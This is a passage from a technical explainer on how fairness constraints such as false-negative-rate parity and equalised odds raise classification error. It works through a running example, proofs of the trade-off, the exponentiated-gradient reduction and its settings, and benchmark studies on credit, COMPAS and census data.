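Agarwal and colleagues describe a simpler variant for designers who would accept a higher error or a small parity violation to avoid random decisions. It trains one model for each point on a fixed grid of multipliers and keeps the model with the best balance of error and parity. With two groups and FNR parity, the grid needs only one dimension, because the adjustments to the two groups' weights must balance out and the change for B's positives therefore determines the change for A's. Equalised odds needs two dimensions for two groups and six for four groups, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

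According to Fairlearn's reference page, grid search uses ten multipliers and a limit of 2 by default. The library's code spreads the multipliers between −2 and 2 and picks the model with the lowest weighted sum of constraint violation and error rate, with equal weights by default.

This grid would probably fail on the running example. The best single model for most purposes accepts B's people at 0.4 and leaves A's threshold alone, with an overall error of 26.5% and a gap of 6.4 points in B's favour. The learner returns it only if the multiplier on B's shortfall is between 0.152 and 0.158, while the values in the default grid are about 0.4 apart. The grid would work better if the score had many values, because the model would then change in small steps as the multiplier rises. In the 2018 experiments, grid search sometimes missed the smallest gaps on the training data but performed almost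 as well as the full method on test data. A designer can use a finer grid around the multipliers that the full method settles on.

### What it costs to withhold the group label

So far the model has taken each person's group, A or B, as an input. This raises the same legal problem as a threshold optimiser. The reduction can also train a model without this input, in which case group membership still affects the weights of the training examples.

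Such a model has to treat everyone with a score of 0.4 alike. There are 500 of them, 200 in A and 300 in B, and 200 of the 500 are truly positive. A multiplier of 0.15 is no longer enough to change their label, because the lower weight on A's 80 positives partly offsets the extra weight on B's 120. The multiplier has to reach about 0.44 before the model accepts them.

| Classifier | TPR in A | TPR in B | Gap | Overall error rate |
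|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 82.8% | 56.8% | 26.0 points | 23.5% |
| With group label, exact parity | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0 | 25.9% |
| Without group label, everyone at 0.4 accepted | 96.6% | 89.2% | 7.4 points | 28.5% |
| Without group label, exact parity | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0 | 32.4% |

Accepting everyone at 0.4 raises the overall error to 28.5% and still leaves a gap of 7.4 points. With the group label, the model could leave the same gap at an error of only 25.2%. The difference comes from the 200 people in A whom the model now also accepts. They add 120 false positives and only 80 true positives, and those true positives raise A's true positive rate, so B's rate must rise further to match it.

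Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would close the remaining gap, but only by labelling everyone positive. The solution with the lowest error refuses a random fifth of the people who score 0.9 and accepts everyone at 0.6 and 0.4. Four in five of the people at 0.9 belong to A, so refusing some of them lowers A's true positive rate more than B's. This achieves exact FNR parity with an overall error of 32.4%. Parity therefore adds 8.9 points to the error without the group label, compared with 2.4 points with it. About 88 of the refused people are true cases, and they are the ones the score identifies most clearly.

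The reduction meets the parity constraint by changing labels in the training data. The multiplier has to rise to about 0.87, and above 0.475 the weight of A's positives turns negative. Learning algorithms don't accept negative weights, so the reduction switches those examples to the negative class and uses the absolute value of the weight. At 0.87, every true positive in A counts in training as a negative example with a weight of about 0.83. Group membership isn't an input to the model, but the model learns to use a high score as a sign that someone belongs to A. Withholding group membership therefore makes the difference in treatment less precise but doesn't prevent it.

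Most real models use more features than a single score, and some may reveal the group, as in Agarwal and colleagues' example of a postcode correlated with race. The better these features predict the group, the closer a model without the label can come to the 25.9% solution, but the more its decisions resemble separate thresholds for each group. If the features reveal nothing about the group beyond what the score does, the error stays nearer to 32.4%.

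Published results for the method can come from models trained with or without the group label as a feature. Agarwal and colleagues included it in their experiments to make the comparison with the threshold optimiser fair. AIF360, IBM's fairness library, drops the group label from the features by default. Two studies of "exponentiated gradient" may therefore differ in whether the model used the group label, and it is worth checking this before comparing their error rates.

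### The settings that govern the trade-off

The slack c has the most direct effect, but it differs from the slack in Cruz and Hardt's linear program, which limits the difference between two groups. According to Fairlearn's guide, the difference_bound setting limits each group's distance from the overall average, so two groups can differ by up to twice its value. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a collection of standardised information sheets on 24 methods, gives the same factor of two for AIF360's grid search.

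The factor of two is an upper limit. In the running example, B has fewer positives than A, so it is further from the average, by 61% of the total gap. A slack of 5 points from the average therefore allows a gap of 8.2 points between the groups, and the overall error falls to 25.1%, compared with 25.4% when the slack of 5 points applies to the gap between the groups. Comparing the two methods with a slack of "0.05" for each would therefore slightly favour the reduction, even though both can reach the same classifiers.

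The cap on the multipliers limits how much the method can increase overall error to reduce a violation. With a cap of 0.1, the multiplier in the example could not reach 0.152, so the gap would stay at 26 points however long the algorithm ran. The model without the group label needs a cap of at least 0.87 for exact parity. Fairlearn's default of 100 is far above either value and limits the excess violation on the training data to about one percentage point if the algorithm converges.

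Fairlearn sets the cap through a parameter called eps, which is one divided by the cap. Before version 0.5.0, eps also set the slack, so an eps of 0.05 meant a cap of 20 and a slack of 5 points. Since then, eps has set only the cap, and the user specifies the slack separately. Studies that report the same eps may therefore have used different slacks. Fairlearn's reference page notes the change but still describes eps as the "allowed fairness constraint violation".

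A higher cap requires more rounds, at least in theory. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most 4ρ²cap² log(K + 1)/ν² rounds, where K is the number of inequalities and ρ, which is at most 2, is the largest violation any classifier can produce. For two groups under FNR parity, a cap of 100 and a tolerance of 0.01, this comes to about 2.6 billion rounds. That is the worst case, and typical runs are much shorter. In an AIF360 example, *demo exponentiated gradient reduction sklearn.ipynb*, the program trained the base model 29 times. Fairlearn stops after 50 rounds by default and returns the mix that came closest to equilibrium. A run that reaches this limit without meeting the tolerance no longer has the guarantee, so users should check whether their run met it.

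Sources differ on how much the technical settings matter. According to the Alan Turing Institute's guide *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, convergence can be slow and sensitive to the learning rate and tolerance. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness in Binary and Multi-class*, varied the learning rate and the cap on seven datasets and found stable results on most of them. However, they tracked a single average of all their accuracy and fairness measures, which could hide a trade-off between the two.

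The base learner, the algorithm that trains each model, determines which classifiers the mix can include. It must support example weights and be flexible enough to express a useful correction. A learner that lacks the group label and can only accept everyone above a single cut-off could not produce the 32.4% solution in the example, because that solution refuses some people at 0.9 while accepting those at 0.6. It could reach exact parity only by treating everyone alike, with an error of at least 47.5%.

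A very flexible learner has the opposite problem. If it memorises the training labels, it misses nobody in either group on those cases. The constraints then hold from the first round, the multipliers do not rise, and the method does nothing about any gap on new cases. Boubekraoui and colleagues compared their version of the method with a rival that changes the training data. Their version compared more favourably when the base learner was XGBoost, a form of boosted decision trees, than when it was a random forest. Memorisation may help to explain the difference. They suggest that XGBoost's gradual updates respond better to changes in the weights, but they did not test either explanation.

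### The generalised version of 2026

The original method handles two classes and, in its usual form, one parity criterion at a time. Boubekraoui and colleagues extend it to any number of classes and to several criteria at once. In their version, each training example has a weight for every class. Each weight combines the penalty for a mistake with the multipliers for that class. The algorithm uses the class with the highest weight as the example's training label, then updates the multipliers as before.

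Their form of equalised odds requires that, among people with the same true class, every group has the same chance of receiving each possible label, so the designer doesn't have to choose a positive class. The number of inequalities grows quickly, reaching 100 for two groups and five classes. They also prove a convergence result for base learners that, as is common in practice, don't find the best classifier in each round. The learner's shortfall carries over in full to the final result, and extra rounds don't remove it.

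These changes make little difference to a designer who wants to equalise error rates in a yes-or-no decision, because the new algorithm is the same as the old one when there are two classes and one criterion. For two classes, it adds only "combined parity", which imposes demographic parity and equalised odds together. When base rates differ, no useful classifier can satisfy both exactly. The share of a group that receives a positive prediction is base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, these shares can be equal only if the TPR equals the FPR, in which case the prediction carries no information about the true label.

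Combined parity is therefore useful only as a compromise with some slack, and it can weaken the criterion the designer cares about most. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, Boubekraoui and colleagues compared the share of each true class that the model labelled correctly for men and for women. The largest gap was 14.0 percentage points for plain logistic regression, 4.2 with equalised odds alone and 11.9 with combined parity.

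## Proofs about when parity raises the overall error rate

In the running example, FNR parity raises the overall error rate from 23.5% to 25.9%, and no algorithm using the same scores and group labels could achieve parity with a lower error rate. In other cases, part of the increase comes from a poor model or a poor choice of method, and sometimes parity leaves the overall error rate unchanged or lowers it.

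### The price of a reversed decision

For someone with a calibrated score of p, a positive label is wrong with probability 1 − p and a negative label with probability p. A threshold of 0.5 gives everyone the label less likely to be wrong, so the expected number of errors is the sum of min(p, 1 − p) over all people.

A parity constraint can add errors only by replacing some people's safer label with the riskier one. Each replacement raises the expected number of errors by the difference between the two probabilities:

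|p − (1 − p)| = |1 − 2p|

| Score | Safer label | Errors added by reversing it | Change in true positives | Errors added per true positive gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | positive | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | positive | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | negative | 0.2 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | negative | 0.8 | +0.1 | 8 |

FNR parity reverses about 240 decisions in group B, all for people who score 0.4. Each reversal adds 0.2 errors on average, for a total of 48 among 2,000 people, which raises the overall error rate by 2.4 percentage points. Finding a true case among people who score 0.1 adds 16 times as many errors as finding one among people who score 0.4, which is why the overall error rate rises from 27.4% to 39.4% when the common true-positive rate goes from 89.2% to 96.6%.

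*The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) proves the general version. Each person whose label changes adds a loss equal to the distance between their score and the ordinary threshold, everyone else adds zero, and the total added loss is the average over everyone. When both kinds of error carry equal penalties, this loss is half the error rate, so changing the label of a person with score p adds |1 − 2p| expected errors. The paper also proves that the trade-off curve is convex, so closing the last point of a gap adds at least as much loss as closing the first.

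If scores are spread evenly around 0.5, the difference between the first and last points is large. Moving a group's threshold twice as far reverses twice as many decisions, and each reversal adds twice as many expected errors on average, so the total increase in errors is four times as large. Closing half of a gap therefore adds roughly a quarter as many errors as closing all of it. This doesn't happen in the running example because all 240 people have the same score, which makes the curve for FNR parity a straight line.

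### A weight on each group's positives

The best rule under FNR parity gives each group its own threshold, with some randomisation if many people score exactly at the threshold.

Any such threshold is also the best one for somebody who counts each missed case in that group as w errors instead of one. A negative label then has an expected cost of wp and a positive label a cost of 1 − p. The positive label is better when wp > 1 − p, which means

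p > 1/(1 + w)

The quantity w − 1 is the number of extra errors the rule accepts for one more true positive in the group. If w − 1 is negative, the rule gives up true positives to reduce errors.

Parity ties the groups' weights together. Raising the common true-positive rate by one percentage point takes 3.7 more true positives in B and 5.8 more in A. At the optimum, the errors this adds in one group must equal the errors it saves in the other:

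370 × (w_B − 1) = 580 × (1 − w_A)

B's threshold of 0.4 implies a weight of 1.5, so A's weight is 0.68. The exponentiated-gradient reduction settles on the same weights.

FNR parity in effect weights a missed case in B about 2.2 times as heavily as one in A. Someone who thinks all misses are equally bad could object, and a supporter of parity could reply that B's cases have been missed more often for too long. The proof shows what weights the constraint implies, but it doesn't settle that disagreement.

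Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, write the same thresholds in terms of one multiplier λ on the gap between the groups. The weight is 1 + λ/π_g in the group that parity helps and 1 − λ/π_g in the other, where π_g is the share of all cases that are positives in group g. In the running example λ is 0.0925, which equals the reduction in overall error from each point of slack. Sharma and colleagues use the formula to estimate the whole trade-off curve from people's probabilities and groups, without using their features or training a fair model. A designer can then compare a method's actual error with the lowest error possible at the same gap.

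How much parity raises the overall error also depends on the penalty for each type of error. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* cites estimates that a false negative in predicting reoffending costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. At a ratio of 2.6, the best threshold without a parity constraint is 0.28. Everyone at 0.4 would then already get a positive label, and the FNR gap between A and B would be only 7.4 percentage points.

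If the classifier can't use the group label, the weight must vary with the features. A result of Menon and Williamson implies that each person's weight is an average of the two group weights, in proportion to each group's share of the positives with the same features. In the example, A makes up 80% of the positives who score 0.9 and 40% of those who score 0.4. At exact parity, the weight is about 0.1 for people at 0.9 and about 2 for people at 0.4, so their thresholds are roughly 0.9 and 0.33. This explains why the reduction, without the group label, finds the odd solution of refusing some people at 0.9 and accepting everyone at 0.4.

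### Why equalised odds adds more errors

In the running example, FNR parity leaves B with a higher FPR than A. Equalised odds also requires equal FPRs, so no group can operate above the lowest ROC curve.

The best common point adds 83 errors, compared with 48 for FNR parity. Sixty of the 83 come from giving a positive label to all 300 people in B at 0.4. The other 23 are in group A, where FNR parity added none. About 20 of these come from giving a positive label to half of A's people at 0.4, and the remaining 3 from ignoring the score for a few people so that the classifier performs no better on A than on B.

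*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that equalised odds needs a second set of multipliers, for the false-positive rates. Each group then has a weight v on its negatives as well as a weight w on its positives, and its threshold is v/(v + w).

Equalised odds can raise the overall error much more than FNR parity does, even when base rates are equal. Suppose that two equally large groups both have a base rate of 50%, and that a model's scores predict outcomes perfectly in the first group but are uninformative in the second. Without a constraint, the error rate is 0% in the first group and 50% in the second, or 25% overall. FNR parity leaves the overall error at 25%, because the classifier can label everyone in the second group positive, which gives both groups a true-positive rate of 100%. Under equalised odds, the overall error doubles to 50%. The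 true-positive and false-positive rates are always equal to each other in the second group, so they must be equal in the first group too. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) constructs a case of this kind, in which noise aimed at one group leaves only rules that ignore the data.

Equalising error rates can make one group worse off without helping the other. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) identify when this happens, taking fairness to mean a small gap between the groups' average errors. They call the inputs group-balanced if the best rule for each group gives that group a lower error than the other, and closing the gap efficiently then never requires raising both groups' errors. If the inputs are instead group-skewed, beyond some point the gap shrinks only if both groups' errors rise. Skew may arise when the data are more accurate for one group, for example because hospitals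 keep better records on richer patients.

Requiring equalised odds rather than only FNR parity adds little overall error if the scores of people with the same true label have nearly the same distribution in both groups. Jang, Shi and Wang (2021) prove in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* that, once the false-negative rates are equal, the remaining FPR gap is at most the largest difference between the groups' score distributions among negatives, plus a multiple of the largest difference among positives.

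### How close a corrected score comes to the best possible

The calculations so far take the score as given, but a better model might satisfy parity with fewer errors. Hardt and colleagues prove a limit on how much a weaker score can add to the loss:

loss of the corrected classifier ≤ loss of the best classifier that satisfies parity + 2√2 × d

Here d measures the distance between the model's score and the best possible score, which is the true probability of a positive label given all the features and the group. For each threshold and each combination of group and true label, the two scores may place different shares of people above the threshold, and d is the largest such difference.

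In the proof, if the shares differ by at most d, each point on a group's ROC curve moves by at most √2 × d. Some point within 2d of the best common point is then still available to both groups. The loss changes by at most √2 times the distance between these two points if neither kind of mistake has a penalty above 1. The theorem covers both equalised odds and FNR parity.

The limit compares the corrected classifier with the best one that satisfies parity, so it doesn't measure how much error parity itself adds. It is also loose. A distance d of one percentage point between the model's score and the best possible score allows 2.8 points of extra error, more than the whole effect of parity in the running example. Jang and colleagues prove a tighter limit, but nobody can calculate d for a real model, because the best possible score is unknown.

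The guarantee is weak when d is large. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) show in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* how badly the correction can fail in that case. In one version of their example, half of all cases are positive, group membership matches the true label 95% of the time, and the only other feature matches the label 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to group membership. The most accurate classifier ignores this feature and labels everyone in one group positive and everyone in the other negative, with an error of 5%.

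A threshold optimiser that has only those labels can't tell two members of the same group apart. It can equalise the rates only by giving everyone the same chance of a positive label, which raises the error to 50%. A classifier that uses the feature alone satisfies equalised odds with an error of 10%. Correcting the labels therefore adds 45 points of error, although parity requires adding only 5 here.

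The optimiser could match the classifier based on the feature if it used predicted probabilities. People whose feature and group point in opposite directions score about 0.68 in one group and 0.32 in the other. A threshold of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would reverse the labels of only these people. They make up 14% of the population, and each reversal adds 0.36 errors on average, so the overall error rate would rise by the same 5 percentage points.

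In Woodworth and colleagues' other example, correction after training fails even when it can use the model's scores. A linear model limited to one input uses group membership, so its score doesn't depend on the feature. The correction again gives a constant prediction, with a squared error of 0.25, while the best fair model of the same kind has a squared error of at most 0.09. Retraining under the parity constraint can find that model because it can change which input the model uses. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, training has to take parity into account. They also prove that finding the best fair classifier this way is computationally hard.

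These examples are artificial, and a flexible model that outputs probabilities would avoid both failures. They are still a good reason to be suspicious of a threshold optimiser when the underlying model is very simple and relies heavily on the sensitive attribute.

### When parity is free or lowers the error

A perfect classifier satisfies FNR parity and equalised odds at no cost, which Hardt and colleagues count as a main advantage over demographic parity.

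An imperfect classifier can also have a small cost. With two groups, a designer can always reach FNR parity by turning a random selection of the better-served group's positive labels into negative ones. This adds at most one error for each true positive lost, so the best correction can't add more than

FNR gap × share of all cases that are positives in the better-served group

For the running example, the limit is 7.5 points, three times the actual increase in overall error. The limit is much more informative when the outcome is rare. If the better-served group's positives make up 2% of all cases, closing even a 20-point FNR gap adds at most 0.4 points to the overall error. Equalised odds has no such limit, because it also constrains the error rates among the negatives, which are much more numerous.

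Parity also leaves the overall error rate unchanged if the most accurate classifier already meets it, or comes within the allowed tolerance. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) proves this for gaps in false positive rates and in false negative rates. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) describes "ideal" data, for which the best classifier has equal error rates in both groups at every threshold, and therefore under any penalties for the two kinds of error. This condition is demanding, because if calibrated scores have the same distribution for positives in both groups, and likewise for negatives, the groups must have the same base rate unless the scores separate positives from negatives perfectly.

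Parity can reduce the overall error only if the uncorrected rule is worse than it could be. This is often true of rules based on scores that aren't probabilities, such as test marks. A single pass mark chosen to minimise total mistakes will suit the larger group, but it may be too high for a smaller group whose members took the test in a second language. Separate pass marks can then both narrow the FNR gap and reduce total mistakes.

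A score that is miscalibrated for one group has a similar effect. Suppose that the people in B who score 0.4 are actually positive 60% of the time. A single threshold of 0.5 would then have an overall error of 26.5%, and giving about 243 of them a positive label would achieve FNR parity and lower the error to 24.1%. Each reversed decision now removes 0.2 errors on average instead of adding them. Recalibrating B's scores would lower the error further, to 23.5%, because all 300 people would then get a positive label. Parity helps here only because it happens to move B's threshold in the right direction. If the score had overstated B's chances, lowering the threshold would have added even more errors than in the original example.

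### Errors counted against biased labels

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study training data in which some truly positive examples from a disadvantaged group are missing or labelled negative. They prove that training on such data under FNR parity can recover the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels.

Suppose group B makes up a quarter of the population. The best classifier labels half of each group positive and is wrong 20% of the time in both. Half of B's true positives have negative labels in the training data, so only 40% of the people in B whom the best classifier would label positive have a positive label. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that labels everyone in B negative.

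| | Error on recorded labels | Error on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without parity | 21.25% | 27.5% |
| Trained with FNR parity | 23.75% | 20% |

An analyst who had only the recorded labels would conclude that parity costs 2.5 points, when in fact it saves 7.5.

The method works because B's positives are equally likely to be mislabelled whether or not the best classifier would find them. That classifier's measured true-positive rate in B therefore stays at 80%, the same as in A, and the constraint still permits it. The constraint also prevents a classifier from labelling everyone in B negative unless it does the same in A, where the labels are correct. If B is no more than a quarter of the population and the best classifier's error is below a third, the method succeeds for any share of mislabelled positives in B below 100%. If B is too large or the labels are too noisy, the method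 labels everyone negative instead.

Equalised odds rules out the best classifier in this example. B's mislabelled positives count as negatives, so the best classifier's measured FPR is 40% in B and 20% in A. If those positives were missing from the data instead of mislabelled, equalised odds could recover the best classifier under the same conditions as FNR parity.

These results support the general objection that if the labels are biased, a higher error rate measured against them isn't a true increase in error. The objection is right in principle, but whether it applies depends on the facts of the case. In the running example, parity produces 144 more false alarms and 96 more true positives in B. For the correction to add no errors, 24 of those false alarms, or one in six, would have to be positives that the records missed, which would make both numbers 120. The recorded labels can't show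 whether this is so, but re-examining a sample of these people could.

The missed cases would also have to be a fairly random sample of B's positives. If doctors mostly overlook patients with unusual symptoms, and the model overlooks the same patients, B's true FNR is higher than the records show. Equalising the recorded rates would then leave a gap between the groups' true FNRs. The biased labels would make the fairness measure unreliable as well as the accuracy measure.

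Finally, the most accurate classifier on the true labels must itself satisfy parity. Blum and Stangl ensure this by assuming that the groups have equal true base rates and that the best classifier's errors are equally common and evenly spread in both. They accept that this won't hold everywhere, but point to evidence that arrest rates for some crimes differ greatly between groups that commit them at similar rates. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any type of model, but still requires the most accurate classifier to be fair. Where the groups' true risks differ, parity may add errors on the true labels too.

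### The conflict with equal precision

A lower FNR can also make a positive label less reliable. Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* derives an identity that connects it with the base rate and the two error rates in any group:

FPR = base rate/(1 − base rate) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate, they must have different precision, unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives. This holds for every classifier, however good the data. For COMPAS, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and false-negative rates were equal, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times that for white defendants.

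| | Precision in A | Precision in B |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.5 | 80% | 70% |
| FNR parity | 80% | 57% |
| Equalised odds | 74% | 55% |

FNR parity more than doubles the precision gap in the running example, from 10 points to 23. A doctor who follows up the positive labels would find that one in five in A and more than two in five in B are false alarms. If the doctor therefore takes B's labels less seriously, some of the benefit of finding more cases may be lost.

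The identity allows equal false-negative rates and equal precision, as long as the false-positive rates differ. But B's score isn't good enough to achieve this without making A's results worse. To match A's true-positive rate of 82.8% and precision of 80%, B would need a false-positive rate of 12.2%, and the lowest it can reach at that true-positive rate is 37.2%.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, avoid the conflict by letting the base rates change. In their model, people choose how to behave based on how the classifier will treat them, as taxpayers might when they decide whether to comply. The institution first equalises the error rates, then adjusts the fines or rewards in each group until both groups behave alike. Base rates, error rates and precision are then equal, but two people who receive the same decision may face different penalties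 because they belong to different groups. The approach also doesn't help where the classifier can't influence the outcome, as with most diagnoses.

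## Benchmark experiments on public datasets

The error that parity adds can be calculated if a population's true probabilities are known. Models only estimate those probabilities, so researchers have also measured the added error directly, mostly on a small set of public datasets about credit, income, crime and education.

### Credit scores from 2003

The paper that introduced the threshold optimiser applies it to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores run from 300 to 850, and people count as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. The four groups are Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. As described earlier, the lender profits from lending to anyone with more than an 82% chance of repaying. A miss here is a borrower who would not default but whom the lender refuses.

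| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| FNR parity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

FNR parity costs the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit, and equalised odds costs 19.8%. The score separates defaulters from non-defaulters best among white borrowers, and equalised odds prevents the lender from using that advantage. Equalised odds also makes lending more cautious, so reliable borrowers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan than under FNR parity.

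Profit depends on how much each error loses as well as how many errors there are, so a 7.2% loss of profit does not mean a 7.2-point rise in the overall error rate. Suppose a repaid loan earns 18 units and a default loses 82. A loan to a borrower with a 95% chance of repaying then earns 13 units on average, and a loan to one with a 75% chance loses 7. Two loans at 75% therefore lose more on average than one at 95% earns, even though three in four borrowers at 75% repay.

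The calculation treats each group's recorded scores and default rates as the true values, so it has no separate test data. It also uses only the credit score. A lender with better information about each applicant could probably meet the same conditions with a smaller increase in overall error.

### The first test of the reduction

Agarwal and colleagues compared the exponentiated-gradient reduction with a threshold optimiser on four datasets in 2018.

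| Dataset | Cases | Prediction | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex; in a second test, sex combined with race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Race (Black and white) |
| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Race (Black and white) |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Sex |

The experiments kept a quarter of each dataset for testing and used logistic regression and boosted decision trees as base learners. They ran the exponentiated-gradient reduction with slacks from 0.1 to 10 percentage points, under demographic parity and under equalised odds, but not under false negative rate (FNR) parity alone.

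Overall error varied much less than the gaps between groups. Almost every method removed much or all of the gap with little effect on accuracy, except on the Dutch census, where error rose the most relative to its starting level.

The exponentiated-gradient reduction matched or beat the threshold optimiser, within statistical uncertainty. The threshold optimiser left gaps between groups that were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the reduction sometimes achieved this with lower overall error.

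That is weaker evidence for the reduction than it may seem. The COMPAS test set has only about 1,980 people, so an FNR gap of several points can arise by chance. A method can therefore appear to equalise the rates while leaving a real gap of three or four points, which allows a lower overall error. In the running example, five points of slack under equalised odds reduce the overall error from 27.6% to 25.4%.

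### Unequal slack and unequal base models

Cruz and Hardt argue that many later comparisons had the same problem. Researchers typically ran the threshold optimiser at exact equality, because popular software offered no efficient way to relax the condition, and compared it with methods that left some gap.

The other problem is that the methods often start from different models. Suppose that a paper proposes a new training method that uses boosted trees, which have an error of 22% without a constraint and 25% with one. The paper compares it with a threshold optimiser applied to a logistic regression, whose error rises from 24% to 26.5%. The new method's final error is 1.5 points lower only because boosted trees were the better model to begin with, since parity added 3 points to its error and 2.5 to that of the logistic regression.

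Cruz and Hardt separate the two effects with a step they call unprocessing. They take any trained model, including one trained under a fairness constraint, and choose each group's threshold to minimise error, with no parity condition. The result shows how accurate the model's scores are without the constraint. They can then compare models with no constraint, or with the same slack in the parity constraint.

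In the running example, the exponentiated-gradient mix at exact FNR parity gives people in B who score 0.4 a positive label 80% of the time. If we use this 80% as a score and set a threshold above it, they all get a negative label, and this restores the original classifier with its 23.5% error. Retraining changed who got a positive label but added no information about who was truly positive.

### The comparison of 11,000 models

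Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. The tasks are to predict income, employment, commuting time, public health insurance coverage and changes of address, and the datasets have between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows. A sixth dataset, the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), has 49,075 rows and was used to predict heavy use of medical services. Race was the sensitive attribute throughout, and equalised odds was the constraint.

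The researchers combined four ordinary learning algorithms with five fairness methods, including the exponentiated-gradient reduction and its grid-search variant. Counting the ordinary algorithms on their own, this made 20 combinations, and they trained each one 50 times with randomly chosen settings, for 1,000 models per experiment. Each of the five survey tasks had one experiment with four racial groups and one with two. MEPS had one experiment with three groups, bringing the total to 11 experiments and 11,000 models.

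In the survey experiments, Cruz and Hardt used 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. For MEPS, the shares were about 48%, 20% and 32%. In each experiment, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on the validation data and picked the most accurate, ignoring fairness. They then set group thresholds for that model at every level of slack, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all the original models on the test data.

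In all 11 experiments, the single thresholded model matched or beat every rival at every size of gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The best rivals were the exponentiated-gradient reduction and FairGBM, a version of boosted trees with fairness constraints. After unprocessing, the constrained models on the income task had about the same accuracy and gaps as the ordinary ones. Retraining can in principle improve how a model ranks people within a group, but it showed little sign of doing so here.

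The result is consistent with the theorem that correcting a near-optimal score gives a near-optimal fair classifier. Cruz and Hardt suggest that boosted trees produce close to the best possible scores on tabular datasets like these. None of their models behaved like the artificial examples in which correction after training fails badly.

In the study, fairness methods were sometimes useful for finding a good model. On three of the five survey tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Two of these models came from a method that removes correlations with the sensitive attribute from the data, and the third came from grid search. Cruz and Hardt also observed that some fairness methods reached higher test accuracy than ordinary boosted trees, which they suggest may be due to the extra computation. Someone who trains only a few ordinary models might miss these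 gains.

The evidence is also weaker for small datasets. The confidence intervals were widest on MEPS, and a threshold optimiser could appear to match other methods there partly because the test could not detect moderate differences. The study also does not help designers who are not allowed to use the group label when making decisions, since group thresholds require it.

The two methods differ more clearly in computing time. The exponentiated-gradient reduction took about ten times as long to fit as the boosted trees it used, and on some datasets closer to a hundred times. Finding the group thresholds usually took a few seconds once the model had scored the data. To try another slack, a designer can rerun the threshold calculation on the same scores but has to train the reduction again.

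### Four racial groups instead of two

On the income task, the most accurate model had an equalised-odds gap of 38 percentage points across four groups (white, Black, Asian and other), but only 16 points when Cruz and Hardt kept just the white and Black groups. The gap is the largest difference in either error rate between any two groups. Having more groups makes a large gap more likely, because two groups allow only two such differences and four allow twelve. The widest gap on this task probably involved the Asian or "other" group.

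More groups also make exact equalised odds harder to satisfy. Every group has to reach the same pair of error rates, so each additional group can only shrink the set of available pairs. Suppose the running example had a third group of 100 people, half of them positive, whose scores carried no information. To satisfy exact equalised odds, the classifier would then have to ignore the scores in A and B as well, which would raise the error there from 23.5% to 47.5%. Under FNR parity, the classifier could instead label the new group at random with the right true-positive rate, and the error in A and B would stay at 25.9%.

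With only the white and Black groups, four of the five survey tasks had gaps below 10 points before any correction, and two of them, address changes and employment, had gaps below one point. Those two tasks reveal little about how much parity raises overall error, because there is almost nothing to correct. Cruz and Hardt advise against using them with two groups as fairness benchmarks. A study that averages over such tasks will understate how much parity raises overall error where gaps are large.

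### A one-point rise under equalised odds

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) reports numerical results, whereas the earlier studies mostly plot curves. Jiang and Dobriban trained a small neural network on COMPAS, with two groups, and on the survey's income task, with five. One method they tested uses linear post-processing. Like the threshold optimiser, it changes the trained model's decisions but not the model itself. They averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data.

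With each equalised-odds gap limited to a target of five points, this method raised the overall error on COMPAS from 32% to 33%. The FNR gap fell from 27 points to 9 and the FPR gap from 19 to 4. On the income task, the overall error rose from 21% to 22%, while the FNR gap fell from 24 points to 6 and the FPR gap from 9 to 6. These figures are rounded to whole points, so each true increase in overall error could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. Neither FNR gap met the target on the test data.

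Jiang and Dobriban also ran the method for FNR parity alone on the income task, with a looser target of ten points. The FNR gap fell from 25 points to 11, and the overall error fell from 22% to 21%. This drop in error is within the variation between splits, so the safest reading is that closing more than half the gap had no detectable effect on overall error. The result doesn't show that FNR parity adds less error than equalised odds, because the two targets differ.

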